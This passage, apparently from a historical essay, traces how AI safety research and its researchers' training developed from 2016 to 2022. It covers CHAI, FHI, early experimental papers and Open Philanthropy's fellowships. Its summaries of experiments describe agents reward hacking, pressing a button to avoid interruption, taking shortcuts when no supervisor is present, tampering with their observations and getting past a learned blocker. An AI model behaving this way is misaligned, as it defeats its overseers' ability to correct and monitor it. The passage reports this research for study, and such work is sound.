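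Two other papers from 2017 developed the same idea. *Should Robots be Obedient?*, by Smitha Milli and colleagues, showed that a robot performs best if it obeys some orders but not all. CHAI drew the worrying conclusion that companies seeking efficiency would tend to build systems that sometimes disregard their users. *Inverse Reward Design* treated the reward a designer writes as evidence of what the designer wants. Suppose an engineer has tested a delivery robot only on dry streets and rewards it for taking the shortest route. If the robot reaches a frozen pond, it should infer that she probably never considered ponds, and it should go around.

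The group also finished some of MIRI's work. Andrew Critch, one of the researchers MIRI had assigned to its machine learning agenda, moved to CHAI with a result about when two programs that can read each other's code will cooperate. MIRI researchers had conjectured the result but found it difficult to state precisely enough for peer review. Critch developed the mathematics at MIRI, took it through review at CHAI and published it in the *Journal of Symbolic Logic* in 2019.

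The students who wrote CHAI's first theory papers were in a computer science department, and one of their supervisors, Abbeel, was a leading researcher on robots that learn. They still mostly began with theory, as Hutter's students in Canberra did, so a lack of supervisors and machine learning experience cannot be the whole reason why safety researchers did theory. In both places the students worked on their supervisor's problems. Russell wanted systems that people could prove to be beneficial, and proofs require theory. The centre can take only limited credit or blame for its first paper. The paper appeared at NeurIPS, a machine learning conference that accepts submissions in the spring, so Hadfield-Menell and his colleagues had written it before CHAI opened.

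But this theory was closer to machine learning than MIRI's, because it used the standard mathematics of reinforcement learning. CHAI sent most of its papers to the most selective conferences in AI, machine learning and robotics because it did not want safety to remain the concern of what Russell called a "relatively small and cloistered" community. Researchers who read those papers could turn the off-switch game into an experiment without first studying provability logic.

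Experiments followed within a few years. Between 2018 and 2020, CHAI researchers published four papers on robots that learn from real people, and found that people were more complicated than the simple models assumed. In *Adversarial Policies* (2020), Gleave, Dennis, Wild and colleagues attacked simulated agents that had seemed reliable in ordinary tests. They used reinforcement learning to train an opponent against an agent whose training had finished, and the opponent learned to make it fail badly. CHAI researchers later used a similar method to beat programs that play the board game Go better than any human. Russell called the winning strategy silly and said no human would fall for it. These experiments depended on engineers like Wild and on skills that doctoral students in machine learning learn well.

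### FHI's scholarships

FHI set up doctoral scholarships in 2018, two years after CHAI opened. According to Sandberg, the institute funded promising Oxford doctoral (DPhil) students whose research was close to its own and encouraged them to contribute to its work. They came from nearly every division of the university, including engineering, computer science, law, clinical medicine and zoology. A scholar in machine learning had a supervisor in the right department, so FHI didn't have to hire one. FHI could offer colleagues who thought about the risks of advanced AI every day, which the department probably lacked.

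But FHI had no equivalent of the CHAI professors on Berkeley's admissions committee. The money also covered all of the institute's interests, so some of it went to zoologists and doctors. Sandberg doesn't say how many scholars there were or how many of them worked on machine learning, so a direct comparison with CHAI's 25 students is impossible.

The same year, FHI started a Research Scholars Programme, which gave young researchers two years at the institute but no degree. FHI's jobs attracted many applicants, but they often seemed too focused on narrow topics and not interested enough in connecting their research to other people's. FHI meant the programme to correct this. A doctorate tends to encourage such narrowness, so FHI had some reason to want a different kind of training, even though AI safety was short of machine learning specialists.

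Open Philanthropy gave FHI £1.6 million in 2017 and £13.3 million in 2018. The donation that funded the second grant was the largest Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy had received until then, and far larger than CHAI's launch grant. FHI grew to about 40 staff, who filled every available space in its offices.

A large part of the £13.3 million remained unspent. Sandberg blames the Faculty's limited administrative capacity to hire people and its freeze on hiring and fundraising from 2020. One of the institute's administrators invented a unit of work called "the Oxford", equal to the 308 emails that had to be read and written to get one small grant into FHI's account after both the funder and the university had approved it. The lead researchers gradually left, as did many junior ones. FHI's largest team, which studied how governments and companies should manage AI, became an independent nonprofit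 in 2021 to escape the restrictions. In late 2023 the Faculty announced that it would not renew the remaining staff's contracts, and the institute closed on 16 April 2024.

The main account of these years is by Sandberg, an insider, who gives the Faculty's position only briefly and in his own words. A philosophy faculty may have had good reasons to hesitate. It would have had to manage dozens of people on short contracts, many working outside philosophy, and might have been left responsible for them if a single large donor lost interest. We cannot tell from Sandberg's report whether such worries, or others about FHI itself, led to the freeze. His dates and sums are more reliable than his explanation of the Faculty's motives.

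The freeze came at a bad time for the scholarships, because a student who began in 2018 would normally have finished in about 2021 or 2022, just as the institute was losing the people who were supposed to guide the research. FHI's closure did not have to end anyone's doctorate, since the departments could still examine the thesis and award the degree, but it ended the part of the arrangement that had made the training specific to safety. CHAI's students had their degrees, supervisors and colleagues in one place. In 2024, the year FHI closed, Emma Pierson, an affiliated computer scientist at Berkeley, invited doctoral students in CHAI's *Our People* to apply to work with her from the following autumn.

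## 2016 to 2018: the first experimental papers and their authors' training

While CHAI's first students worked mostly on theory, researchers elsewhere published a list in June 2016 of safety problems that were ready for experiments. Three papers reporting experiments followed between June and November 2017. Most of the researchers behind these four papers worked at Google Brain (Google's deep learning group), OpenAI or DeepMind. In May 2016, Coefficient Giving still saw fairly little overlap between the staff of organisations concerned with AI risk and people with substantial experience in mainstream machine learning, so it matters where these researchers learned to do such work.

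### A list of problems ready for experiments

Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, set out five problems that can lead to accidents, by which they meant harmful behaviour that a system's designers did not intend. They illustrated each with an imaginary robot that cleans an office:

- Side effects: the robot knocks over a vase because that lets it clean faster.
- Reward hacking: it earns its reward when it sees no mess, so it disables its own vision.
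- Scalable oversight: it must throw away sweet wrappers but keep stray phones, and it can only occasionally ask people what belongs to them.
- Safe exploration: it may try out ways of mopping, but it must never try putting a wet mop in an electrical socket.
- Distributional shift: it learned to clean in an office, and its habits are dangerous in a factory.

Side effects and reward hacking come from a badly written objective. Oversight becomes a problem when the objective is good but checking it often would take too many resources. The other two can arise even with a perfect objective, because the system is still learning or has learned from unsuitable examples.

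MIRI had already written about some of this. Reward hacking, for example, is a broader version of wireheading, which was on Muehlhauser's 2011 list. But Amodei and colleagues considered MIRI's treatment more philosophical than theirs, and thought that neither MIRI nor FHI had yet focused much on modern machine learning.

Their discussion of side effects shows how they worked. A designer could penalise the robot for every difference between the room now and the room when it started, but the robot would then also stop other people from changing it. The designer could instead compare the room with how it would have looked if the robot had stood still. That removes the first difficulty, but standing still is not harmless for a robot carrying a heavy box. The designer also has to decide how to measure differences, and a spinning fan counts as either constant or constantly changing depending on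 the measure.

The paper also suggested experiments. For distributional shift, a researcher could train a speech recogniser on a standard data set and check whether its confidence drops appropriately on recordings with background noise or an unfamiliar accent. Systems at the time made more mistakes on such recordings, usually with too much confidence. A doctoral student with no interest in superintelligence could have made this an ordinary thesis topic.

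*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* was meant partly to attract such people. Amodei and colleagues thought researchers could discuss accidents productively without extreme scenarios, which sometimes led to imprecise speculation. Jacob Steinhardt, one of the co-authors, had recommended a similar starting point to Muehlhauser in January 2014. Olah (2016) announced the paper on Google's research site in *Bringing Precision to the AI Safety Discussion*, and also described most earlier discussion as hypothetical and speculative. Karnofsky (2016), in a post with the same title as the paper, recommended it as a guide to the research that Open Philanthropy would be most excited to fund.

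*Concrete Problems* reported no new experiments of this kind. It was largely a review, covering 170 papers according to *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (2024). Amodei and colleagues found a sizeable literature on safe exploration and distributional shift, but much less on side effects and reward hacking. University research had therefore covered some of their problems quite well, and the gaps were mostly in problems where a system pursues the wrong objective.

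### Learning a reward from people's choices

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) trained agents using a method that only required people to compare what the agents had done. This is useful for tasks such as making a simulated robot do a backflip, which most people can recognise but for which it is unclear how to write a reward. Inverse reinforcement learning would have required someone to demonstrate the task, which is hard when the robot's body is very unlike a human one.

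At the start the agent behaves randomly. The program shows a person two clips of the agent's behaviour at a time, each one to two seconds long. The person chooses the better clip, calls it a tie or says they can't tell. A separate neural network, called the reward model, learns to give every moment a number so that the clips people prefer have higher totals. The agent then learns by ordinary reinforcement learning, with these numbers as its reward. As the agent's behaviour changes, it provides new clips to compare, so the comparisons, the reward model's training and the agent's training all continue together.

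The reward model turns its totals for two clips, A and B, into a prediction of which one the person will choose:

probability of choosing A = e^(total for A) ÷ (e^(total for A) + e^(total for B))

If A has a total of 2 and B has a total of 1, the predicted chance of A is 7.39 ÷ (7.39 + 2.72), or 73 per cent. Totals of 102 and 101 would give the same prediction, because only the difference matters. If the person chooses B, the fitting process raises the numbers for what happened in B and lowers those for A. Christiano and colleagues also assumed that people answer at random 10 per cent of the time, which lowers the 73 per cent to 71. This adjustment matters more when one clip is obviously better, because it stops a single careless answer from changing the model greatly.

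They normally trained three reward models on different samples of the answers and averaged their outputs. To save time for the people comparing clips, they chose the pairs on which the three models disagreed most, although in some tasks this worked worse than choosing pairs at random.

Contractors who knew nothing about the algorithm made most of the comparisons in the standard tests. They read one or two sentences about the task and typically took three to five seconds per comparison. The researchers taught the new behaviours themselves, each in about an hour.

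| Task | Comparisons by people | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Eight simulated robot tasks | 700 per task | Nearly as good as training on the true reward |
| Seven Atari games | 5,500 per game | Substantial learning on most, as good as or better than the true reward on some |
| Backflips by a one-legged robot | 900 | Repeated backflips, landing upright |
| Moving forward on one leg | 800 | Learned |
| Keeping level with other cars in the game Enduro | About 1,300 | Almost level for much of the time, but confused by changes of background |

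In the robot tasks and Atari games, the agent never saw the true reward, which the researchers used to measure how well it had done. They also tried replacing the people with a program that always preferred the clip with the higher true reward. With 1,400 of the program's answers, the robots did slightly better on average than robots trained directly on the true reward, perhaps because the learned reward also rewarded behaviour that usually led to success later.

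People's answers had a similar advantage in Enduro, where the player has to overtake cars. An agent that drives randomly rarely overtakes any, so it gets little reward to learn from. The contractors tended to favour any progress towards overtaking, and the agent trained on their answers outperformed one trained on the game's own score by a standard algorithm. But in Q*bert, the agent trained on people's answers never got past the first level, possibly because very short clips of that game are confusing.

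In another test, the researchers collected all the comparisons at the start and then left the reward model unchanged. In the table tennis video game Pong, this sometimes produced an agent that had learned to avoid losing points but not to win them, so it played very long rallies. The reward model had captured only part of what people wanted, and the agent maximised that part. People had to keep providing comparisons as the agent improved, which suggests that nobody could safely specify the whole goal before training.

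The experiments were cheap. Christiano and colleagues estimated that training an agent on one Atari game cost about $25, the price of renting a machine with one graphics processor for a day, and that 5,000 comparisons would cost about $36 at the American minimum wage. These figures exclude failed attempts and the researchers' salaries, but a university laboratory or MIRI could still have afforded the equipment.

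The basic idea was not new either. In 2012, Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag published a method that learned from comparisons in the same general way, and Wilson, Fern and Tadepalli published another. That year W. Bradley Knox finished a doctoral thesis at the University of Texas at Austin called *Learning from Human-Generated Reward*, so at least one person had already trained in a closely related subject through the general machine learning pipeline. Christiano and colleagues' main contribution was to make the approach work with deep learning. Akrour's group had tested its method on problems with four moving parts or a small number of possible states, and people had chosen in advance which features of the behaviour mattered. The 2017 agents controlled bodies with dozens of moving parts or learned from the pictures on an Atari screen.

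The new paper was also connected to CHAI. Christiano and colleagues described their method as a special case of the game between a person and a robot that Hadfield-Menell and his co-authors had defined in 2016, with the person limited to stating preferences. But the experiment did not depend on that theory, and the learning method came from elsewhere.

The evidence shows that the method works, but it is less reliable for exact comparisons. Each result with real people came from a single run, while the other results were averages of three or five runs. One of the researchers also gave the answers for two of the robot tasks because time was short. Researchers later trained language models on human feedback, and *Reinforcement Learning from Diverse Human Preferences* (2023) cites two papers on that work alongside this paper.

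### Four hours of watching

Christiano and colleagues did not limit how many mistakes their agents could make while learning. In July 2017, Saunders, Sastry and colleagues examined in *Trial without Error* whether an agent could learn without making a single catastrophic mistake. Three of the four authors were at Oxford and one was at Stanford, and FHI helped fund the work.

In their method, a person checks each of the agent's actions before it takes effect. If the action would be catastrophic, the person substitutes a safe one and the agent receives a penalty. The program records every decision, and these records then train a neural network, the Blocker, to make the same decisions. When the Blocker is accurate enough, it permanently replaces the person.

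Saunders and Sastry watched the agent themselves for about four and a half hours, while the games ran slowly. They defined a catastrophe for each of three Atari games. In Pong it was moving the paddle close to the bottom of the screen, in Space Invaders it was shooting the agent's own defensive barriers, and in Road Runner it was dying on the first level.

Without supervision, an agent caused more than ten thousand catastrophes in each game. In Pong and Space Invaders, the human and then the Blocker prevented every catastrophe, and the agents still learned to play well. The Pong Blocker even stopped an agent that the researchers had rewarded for entering the forbidden zone.

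In Road Runner, the method reduced deaths from about one in every 200 frames to one in 10,000. The game has a flaw that lets a player score more by dying at the right moment and repeating part of the first level. An early Blocker prevented the usual way of doing this, but after 16 million frames the agent learned to wait for the coyote in the top right corner of the screen. The Blocker apparently failed to block this because it looked unlike the training examples. The researchers then spent 20 minutes correcting mistakes in the Blocker's 20,000 training frames and retrained it, which cut the death rate by a factor of 20.

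They also tested whether a large penalty was enough if no one blocked the action. It was not, and in Pong they traced the failure to forgetting. An agent that had learned to stay out of the forbidden zone gradually forgot this as it learned other things, and had to enter the zone again to relearn it. When the researchers stopped a trained agent's learning and removed the randomness from its choices, it made no further attempts to enter the zone. A theorist who assumed an agent with perfect memory would not have found this problem.

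The main difficulty was the human time involved. Saunders and colleagues estimated it as follows:

time = seconds per observation × observations per attempted catastrophe × attempted catastrophes needed

In Pong, a person had to watch the agent for 0.8 × 166 × 120 seconds, or a little over four hours, to collect 120 examples of dangerous moves. The agent attempted one every 166 observations because it was still bad at avoiding them, while a trained agent attempted one in about 100,000. If the agent had started out that careful, collecting the same 120 examples would have taken 0.8 × 100,000 × 120 seconds, or about 110 days of continuous watching. The researchers expected at least a year for Montezuma's Revenge, where an agent may need 100 million frames to reach every dangerous ledge.

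Saunders and colleagues concluded that their version of the method would not scale even to other Atari games. They suggested calling the person only when the agent approached danger or entered an unfamiliar situation, or using agents that look for catastrophes early. Human attention remains a limit in robotics, where most such systems still rely on a person to watch the robot and decide when to step in, according to *UniIntervene++* (2026).

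The catastrophes were artificial, and the researchers chose ones that a person could prevent at the last moment. Real dangers would usually be harder to spot, so the failure to scale is more convincing than the successes. A small group could manage the project because it took the Atari environment and its learning algorithms from public code, much of it released by OpenAI, and added the Blocker.

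### Gridworlds

*AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, November 2017) introduced nine small test worlds covering eight safety problems. Each world is a grid of at most ten squares by ten, on which an agent moves one square at a time. The agent usually gains 50 points for reaching a goal and loses 1 for every step. It sees this reward, but each world also has a hidden score that measures what the designers actually want.

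One of these worlds is close to the simulated room with an off switch. The short route to the goal crosses a square that freezes the agent half of the time, and a frozen agent loses a point per step until the episode ends after 100 steps. A detour takes the agent over a button that disables the freezing. The short route takes 8 steps and the detour 12, according to *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* (2026), which reused five of the worlds. The agent can therefore expect:

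- Short route: (0.5 × 42) + (0.5 × −100) = −29
- Detour over the button: 38

An agent that only maximizes its reward presses the button. The hidden score ignores episodes in which the agent froze, so the short route scores 42 and the detour scores 38. The designers want an agent that takes the short route even though someone may stop it.

Leike and colleagues trained two standard deep learning agents, A2C and Rainbow. A2C learned to press the button, but Rainbow was indifferent to interruptions. Rainbow estimates an action's value by assuming it will make the best choices afterwards, so interruptions imposed from outside do not lower a route's value. Laurent Orseau, who co-wrote the Gridworlds paper, and FHI's Stuart Armstrong had predicted this mathematically in 2016. But Leike's team had to adjust the program so that Rainbow learned from the action that took place and not the one it had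 proposed, a detail that is easy to miss when working on paper.

The same way of learning made Rainbow fail in another world, where the agent can drink whisky on its way to gold. The whisky is worth 5 points but makes most of the agent's later moves random. Rainbow estimated the value of drinking as if it would still walk straight to the gold afterwards, so it drank. A version that learned from its actual behaviour avoided the whisky. The property that helps an algorithm pass one safety test may therefore make it fail another.

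Both agents did badly on most of the other hidden scores. In one world, a box blocks the direct path. Pushing it into a corner saves two steps and earns 45 points instead of 43, but the agent cannot move it back, and the hidden score drops to 35. Both agents ignored whether they could undo the move. In another world, a shortcut brings a punishment only when a supervisor is present, and both agents took it whenever the supervisor was away.

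Leike and colleagues judged agents by a score the agents could not see. They answered the objection that this is unfair by arguing that designers often fail to write down everything they want, and that an agent should then follow the spirit of its instructions. That is a good reason to build the tests, but it also means that the failures were predictable, as they acknowledged, so the results are more useful for demonstrating problems than for discovering them.

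The lava world was a fairer test, because the visible reward already penalized the agent for entering the lava. After a million training steps, the researchers moved a bridge over the lava by one square. The agents then averaged −72.5 and −78.5, and some ran straight into the lava or kept bumping into the same wall.

Even these small environments took skill to use. The researchers ran each agent 20 times, discarded the worst five runs and did "quite a bit" of tuning before the agents could maximise their observed reward.

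DeepMind supplied the practical experience, but some of the ideas came from the older institutes. Max Harms and others at MIRI helped develop the world with the absent supervisor. Toby Ord, a philosopher at FHI, suggested one in which an agent should water tomatoes but can instead alter what it sees so that they look watered. Both trained agents altered what they saw. MIRI and FHI could evidently contribute to experiments when someone else had the practical experience.

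*Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) presents the boards from the 2017 worlds as text and uses them to test language models.

### The nineteen authors

Nineteen people wrote these four papers, and five of them worked on two each. Thirteen were at Google Brain, OpenAI or DeepMind when at least one of their papers appeared. Five gave only a university as their employer, and Tom Brown gave none. Nobody listed MIRI. People marked "not checked" in the table may well have had a doctorate or a supervisor interested in safety.

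| Author | Work | Employer at the time | Highest degree and subject | Supervisor guided them on safety? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dario Amodei | *Concrete Problems*, *Human Preferences* | Google Brain, then OpenAI | Doctorate, subject not checked; biophysics postdoc in 2013 | Not checked |
| Chris Olah | *Concrete Problems* | Google Brain | Not checked | Not checked |
| Jacob Steinhardt | *Concrete Problems* | Stanford | Not checked; computer science graduate student in 2013 | Not checked |
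| Paul Christiano | *Concrete Problems*, *Human Preferences* | UC Berkeley, then OpenAI | Not checked | Not checked |
| John Schulman | *Concrete Problems* | OpenAI | Not checked | Not checked |
| Dan Mané | *Concrete Problems* | Google Brain | Not checked | Not checked |
| Jan Leike | *Human Preferences*, *Gridworlds* | DeepMind | PhD, theory of reinforcement learning | Yes, in a broad sense: Marcus Hutter, on general AI |
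| Tom Brown | *Human Preferences* | None listed | Not checked | Not checked |
| Miljan Martic | *Human Preferences*, *Gridworlds* | DeepMind | Not checked | Not checked |
| Shane Legg | *Human Preferences*, *Gridworlds* | DeepMind | PhD, theory of general AI | Hutter supervised him on general AI; safety not checked |
| William Saunders | *Trial without Error* | Oxford | Not checked | Not checked |
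| Girish Sastry | *Trial without Error* | Oxford | Not checked | Not checked |
| Andreas Stuhlmüller | *Trial without Error* | Stanford | Not checked | Not checked |
| Owain Evans | *Trial without Error* | Oxford | Not checked | Not checked |
| Victoria Krakovna | *Gridworlds* | DeepMind | Not checked | Not checked |
| Pedro Ortega | *Gridworlds* | DeepMind | Not checked | Not checked |
| Tom Everitt | *Gridworlds* | DeepMind and Australian National University | Doctoral student, safety of general AI | Yes, Hutter |
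| Andrew Lefrancq | *Gridworlds* | DeepMind | Not checked | Not checked |
| Laurent Orseau | *Gridworlds* | DeepMind | Not checked | Not checked |

This is enough to classify only five people, provisionally. Leike and Everitt came from Hutter's group in Canberra, the nearest thing to a safety-specific pipeline at the time. Legg is a borderline case because Hutter supervised him too, but years earlier and on how to define and measure intelligence. Steinhardt probably belongs to the general machine learning pipeline. Amodei, who had been a biophysicist, probably came from neither. The provisional count is two from a safety-specific pipeline (three with Legg), one from the general pipeline and one from neither. The other fourteen people are unclassified and could change any of these totals.

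The authors' earlier publications show some of their skills, though not who taught them. Amodei was the lead author of a 2015 paper on speech recognition with deep learning, so he had learned the methods by then, whatever his doctorate was in. Schulman, working with Pieter Abbeel, who later helped start CHAI, had led the work on one of the two learning algorithms that Christiano and colleagues used. Christiano had worked with MIRI on probability and self-reference, and by 2016 he was the lead author of a paper on transferring a robot's skills from simulation to the real world. Orseau had been publishing theory about self-modifying agents since 2011. At least some of the authors had therefore moved from theory or another science to experiments without needing a new doctorate.

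Hutter's students were prominent in this work despite their small number. Legg and Leike worked on both of DeepMind's papers and Everitt worked on one, although all three had trained mostly in theory. Legg had also co-founded DeepMind, which may partly explain why people with his background were there.

### Advisers, grants and a small circle

Amodei, Christiano, Olah and Steinhardt, the four technical advisers who helped Open Philanthropy review MIRI in 2016, all co-wrote *Concrete Problems*. Amodei and Christiano also worked on the preferences paper. Karnofsky disclosed in his post that four of the *Concrete Problems* authors were advisers and friends.

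The connection affects how much weight his praise deserves. In the same year, these four advised a funder on the value of MIRI's mathematics and published an alternative programme that the funder was eager to support. They may have been right about both. But their advice and paper reflected the same view of which research would be useful, so the funder's enthusiasm was not independent evidence for that view.

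The researchers were also connected through funding and through comments on each other's drafts. According to Open Philanthropy's *Future of Life Institute grant*, Amodei helped review first-round applications for the institute's 2015 research programme, to which Open Philanthropy contributed $1,186,000. Grants from that programme supported Christiano's part in *Concrete Problems* and everyone who wrote *Trial without Error*. Evans read drafts of both DeepMind papers, Leike commented on Evans's, and David Krueger, who had once found nobody in Montreal thinking about the subject, commented on *Concrete Problems* and *Trial without Error*. The nineteen authors therefore can't be treated as independent cases of people finding a way into safety research.

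Even a complete table would be a small sample selected for success. It would leave out people who tried similar experiments and failed, and students who wanted to try but found no supervisor. It also would not show how many people each pipeline trained. If Hutter had supervised ten students on general AI, for example, three authors would be 30 per cent of them. The general pipeline was far larger, so ten of the nineteen authors could have come from it and still been only a tiny fraction of its graduates.

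## 2018 to 2022: fellowships for machine learning PhD students

In May 2018, Open Philanthropy, the largest funder of AI safety, began recruiting directly from general machine learning PhD programs. Its *Open Phil AI Fellowship — 2018 Class* (2018) announced support for seven doctoral students at Stanford, Oxford, ETH Zurich, MIT, Berkeley and Carnegie Mellon. Open Philanthropy chose them for academic excellence, technical knowledge, careful reasoning, and interest in making the long-term effects of AI central to their research. The fellows did not have to write a thesis on safety and had "a broad mandate" to work out which research would be most valuable and pursue it.

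Each fellow received tuition and fees, $40,000 a year to live on, and $10,000 a year for research expenses. In about 2019, the funding lasted through the fifth year of the doctorate, according to GradFund, Rutgers University's guide to graduate funding. By October 2021, fellows could receive up to five years of funding and then apply for renewal, according to a call for applications posted to a mailing list for women in machine learning (Bergal, 2021, *Open Phil AI Fellowship*).

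The fellowship was also meant to create a community. Open Philanthropy planned to bring the fellows together once or twice a year to learn about one another's work and meet other researchers with the same interests. This was sensible, but one or two meetings a year are a poor substitute for CHAI's weekly seminars and shared offices.

### A bet on existing departments

Fellowships were easier to set up than another center like CHAI, which would have needed another professor like Stuart Russell to lead it. The students were already in PhD programs, their advisers would teach them to do research, and the funder did not have to persuade a university to hire anyone.

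Open Philanthropy expected to spend about $5.9 million over five years on the 25 fellows in the first three classes. CHAI's five-year launch grant was about the same size, and the centre had a similar number of doctoral students by 2020, although it also had other income.

The fellowships were a bet that some of these students would move towards safety if they were free to. Unlike students paid from a professor's grant, fellows did not have to work on whatever the grant required. But they still needed their advisers' time and judgement, so the freedom probably helped most when advisers already had some sympathy for the subject.

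Open Philanthropy also funded people who were already committed to AI safety. In 2018, it granted about $159,000 over two years to two AI researchers it described as "value-aligned and qualified", as part of its effort to expand technical AI safety. This was about an eighth of what it promised the first class of fellows. FHI's Oxford scholarships, which began the same year, were also for students whose research was close to the institute's own.

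### Five classes

Open Philanthropy reported that applications to its AI fellowship stayed level for the 2019 class (*Open Phil AI Fellowship — 2019 Class*, 2019) and had more than doubled by the 2020 class (*Open Phil AI Fellowship — 2020 Class*, 2020).

| Class | Fellows | Applicants | Expected cost over five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 7 | More than 180 | $1,245,000 or $1,135,000 |
| 2019 | 8 | More than 175 | $2,325,000 |
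| 2020 | 10 | More than 380 | $2,300,000 |
| 2021 | 4 or 5 | 397 | $1,000,000 or $1,300,000 |
| 2022 | 11 | Not published | $1,840,000 |

The lower figure for 2018 comes from *Open Phil AI Fellowship — 2018 Class* (2018), published by Good Ventures, the foundation that funds many of the grants Open Philanthropy recommends. The University of Oxford's *DPhil student Ruth Fong selected as AI Fellow* also put the total at about $1.1 million, so the lower figure was probably the first estimate and the higher one a later revision. Open Philanthropy had warned that tuition costs and exchange rates might change the amount.

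For 2021, Open Philanthropy announced four fellows and $1,000,000 in funding but listed five people: Collin Burns, Jared Quincy Davis, Jesse Mu, Meena Jagadeesan and Tan Zhi-Xuan. Good Ventures reports five fellows and $1,300,000. The correct number is almost certainly five, since the extra $300,000 is about what one more fellow would cost.

Few fellows seem to have received a full five years of support. Living costs and research expenses would come to $250,000 over five years, before tuition, but the 2018 class cost at most $178,000 per person. Several of those fellows were already well into their doctorates.

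The 2021 fellowship had 397 applicants for five places, so it accepted about one in eighty. By then, many machine learning students were willing to tell a funder that they cared about AI's long-term effects. It is unclear how many would have acted on that interest, since expressing it in an application takes little effort.

### What the fellows were working on

The table sorts the first 25 fellows by what they were studying when Open Philanthropy chose them, based on the short biographies in the class announcements. The safety category includes fellows whose stated aim was to make AI safe or give it human values. Adjacent work covers reliability, fairness, interpretability and learning what people want. General AI development covers making systems more capable or cheaper, or understanding how they learn.

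| Fellow | Class | Research interest when chosen | Group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aditi Raghunathan | 2018 | Provable reliability and fairness, especially under attack | Adjacent |
| Felix Berkenkamp | 2018 | Robots that learn safely | Adjacent |
| Ruth Fong | 2018 | What neural networks represent internally | Adjacent |
| Chris Maddison | 2018 | Methods of inference and optimisation | General |
| Michael Janner | 2018 | Flexible, human-like problem-solving | General |
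| Noam Brown | 2018 | Strategic reasoning with hidden information | General |
| Jon Gauthier | 2018 | How people acquire and understand language | Other |
| Smitha Milli | 2019 | Systems better aligned with human values | Safety |
| Andrew Ilyas | 2019 | Robust and reliable learning | Adjacent |
| Julius Adebayo | 2019 | Privacy, fairness and robustness | Adjacent |
| Lydia T. Liu | 2019 | Reliability and long-term social effects | Adjacent |
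| Pratyusha Kalluri | 2019 | Concepts inside learned models | Adjacent |
| Siddharth Karamcheti | 2019 | Agents that understand language and act safely | Adjacent |
| Aidan Gomez | 2019 | Scaling up neural networks | General |
| Max Simchowitz | 2019 | Learning and decisions over time | General |
| Dan Hendrycks | 2020 | The components of safe AI | Safety |
| Ethan Perez | 2020 | Answering questions that people cannot | Adjacent |
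| Frances Ding | 2020 | Reliability and fair social effects | Adjacent |
| Leqi Liu | 2020 | Inferring preferences from behaviour | Adjacent |
| Peter Henderson | 2020 | Robust decisions and thorough evaluation | Adjacent |
| Alex Tamkin | 2020 | Learning general-purpose representations | General |
| Clare Lyle | 2020 | Theory of how learning generalises | General |
| Cody Coleman | 2020 | Cheaper machine learning | General |
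| Dami Choi | 2020 | Faster, more reliable training | General |
| Stanislav Fort | 2020 | Science of deep learning, and its uses in physics | Other |

Two of the 25 were working on safety, twelve on adjacent subjects, nine on general AI development and two on something else. Several of these classifications are debatable. Perez wanted systems to learn things that nobody could teach them by example. This would make them more capable, but it also raises the safety problem of how to supervise a system that knows more than its supervisor. Generously counting him, Leqi Liu, Berkenkamp and Karamcheti as safety researchers would still bring the group to only six.

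Some fellows were making AI more powerful. Brown had built Libratus, the first program to beat top professionals at no-limit poker. Gomez was looking for ways to scale single neural networks towards trillions of parameters, the adjustable numbers that a network learns, though he was also interested in the risks of applying machine learning. Someone who fears advanced AI might reasonably object to paying for this work from a safety budget. The best response is probably that leading researchers will influence how companies and universities build AI, so it helps if some of them have thought about the dangers. That argument depends on the fellowship changing what they think or do.

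The two fellows in the safety group already had suitable supervisors. Milli worked with Anca Dragan, one of CHAI's founding professors, and had led the paper *Should Robots be Obedient?* two years before her award. Hendrycks's advisers at Berkeley included Jacob Steinhardt, a safety researcher with general machine learning training who had co-written *Concrete Problems*. By 2021 Steinhardt was advising three Open Phil fellows (Hendrycks, Ding and Jagadeesan).

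By the same test, eight of the eleven people Open Philanthropy chose in 2022 were working on safety, and Lauro Langosco's biography listed AI alignment as his main interest. Five of the eight also held a Future of Life Institute fellowship restricted to existential safety, and the two funders split the cost of those five equally. Of the six people Open Philanthropy supported alone, three were working on safety, still a far higher share than the earlier two in 25.

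The funder may have begun to put more weight on the subject of the research, or students may have become more willing to describe their work as alignment. There were also more places to learn about alignment. Six of the eleven had studied or worked at CHAI or were students of David Krueger, who was by then supervising at Cambridge. One of the six, Adam Gleave, was in his fifth year and had already published his experiments on adversarial policies. Most of the fellowship's safety researchers were near professors who already cared about the subject, so funding supervisors and funding students were less separate than they had looked in 2018.

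### Was the research relevant enough?

Ryan Carey, who worked on AI risk, criticised the fellowship in the comments on *Open Philanthropy* (Gertler, 2020), a repost of the funder's annual review on the Effective Altruism Forum. He thought the fellowship gave a lot of weight to applicants' supervisors, universities and publications, and very little to the relevance of their research. In his own work, he had come across only a few papers by anyone in the first three classes. Better-informed people had told him that excellent researchers in unrelated areas tend to take the money without changing direction much. He said this sounded about right and that he had not heard anyone argue the opposite.

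Catherine Olsson, who helped select the 2020 class for Open Philanthropy, asked Carey to see the fellowship as a community built slowly over several years, not only as individual scholarships. Carey answered that a community's effects might still depend on whether its members' interests were relevant. Olsson offered to explain her thinking in a call and Carey accepted, but four months later they had not spoken.

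In another forum discussion, Catherine Olsson said that the fellows were "mostly not early-career 'AI safety' researchers". The person she was answering replied that the case for funding them must then differ considerably from the case for funding safety students, and left them out of the comparison. This was fair, because if the fellows were not there to do safety research, someone needed to explain how funding their doctorates would reduce the risk from AI. Olsson chose not to set out the whole case in public.

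Carey's evidence was weaker than his reasoning. Open Philanthropy had announced the 2020 class that same month, so those ten students had not had time to respond to the fellowship, and even the first class had been funded for only two years. He was also judging by the papers that had reached him, and adjacent work may turn out to be useful later. Fong is an example. In 2018 she told Oxford that understanding neural networks would help people find failures such as "AI reflecting human biases", and did not mention loss of control or extinction. Four years later, Good Ventures' *Funding for AI Alignment Projects Working With Deep Learning Systems* (2022) listed her, by then at Princeton, among the recipients of grants for interpretability, which at least its funders had come to count as alignment research.

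Maddison's case is harder to reconcile with the theory that fellows would spread an interest in safety. By 2020 he was supervising Dami Choi, a new fellow, at Toronto, so within two years the programme had one fellow helping to train another. Research fields sustain themselves through this kind of training, but neither fellow's biography mentioned safety, and the training may simply have been in machine learning.

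### What did the money change?

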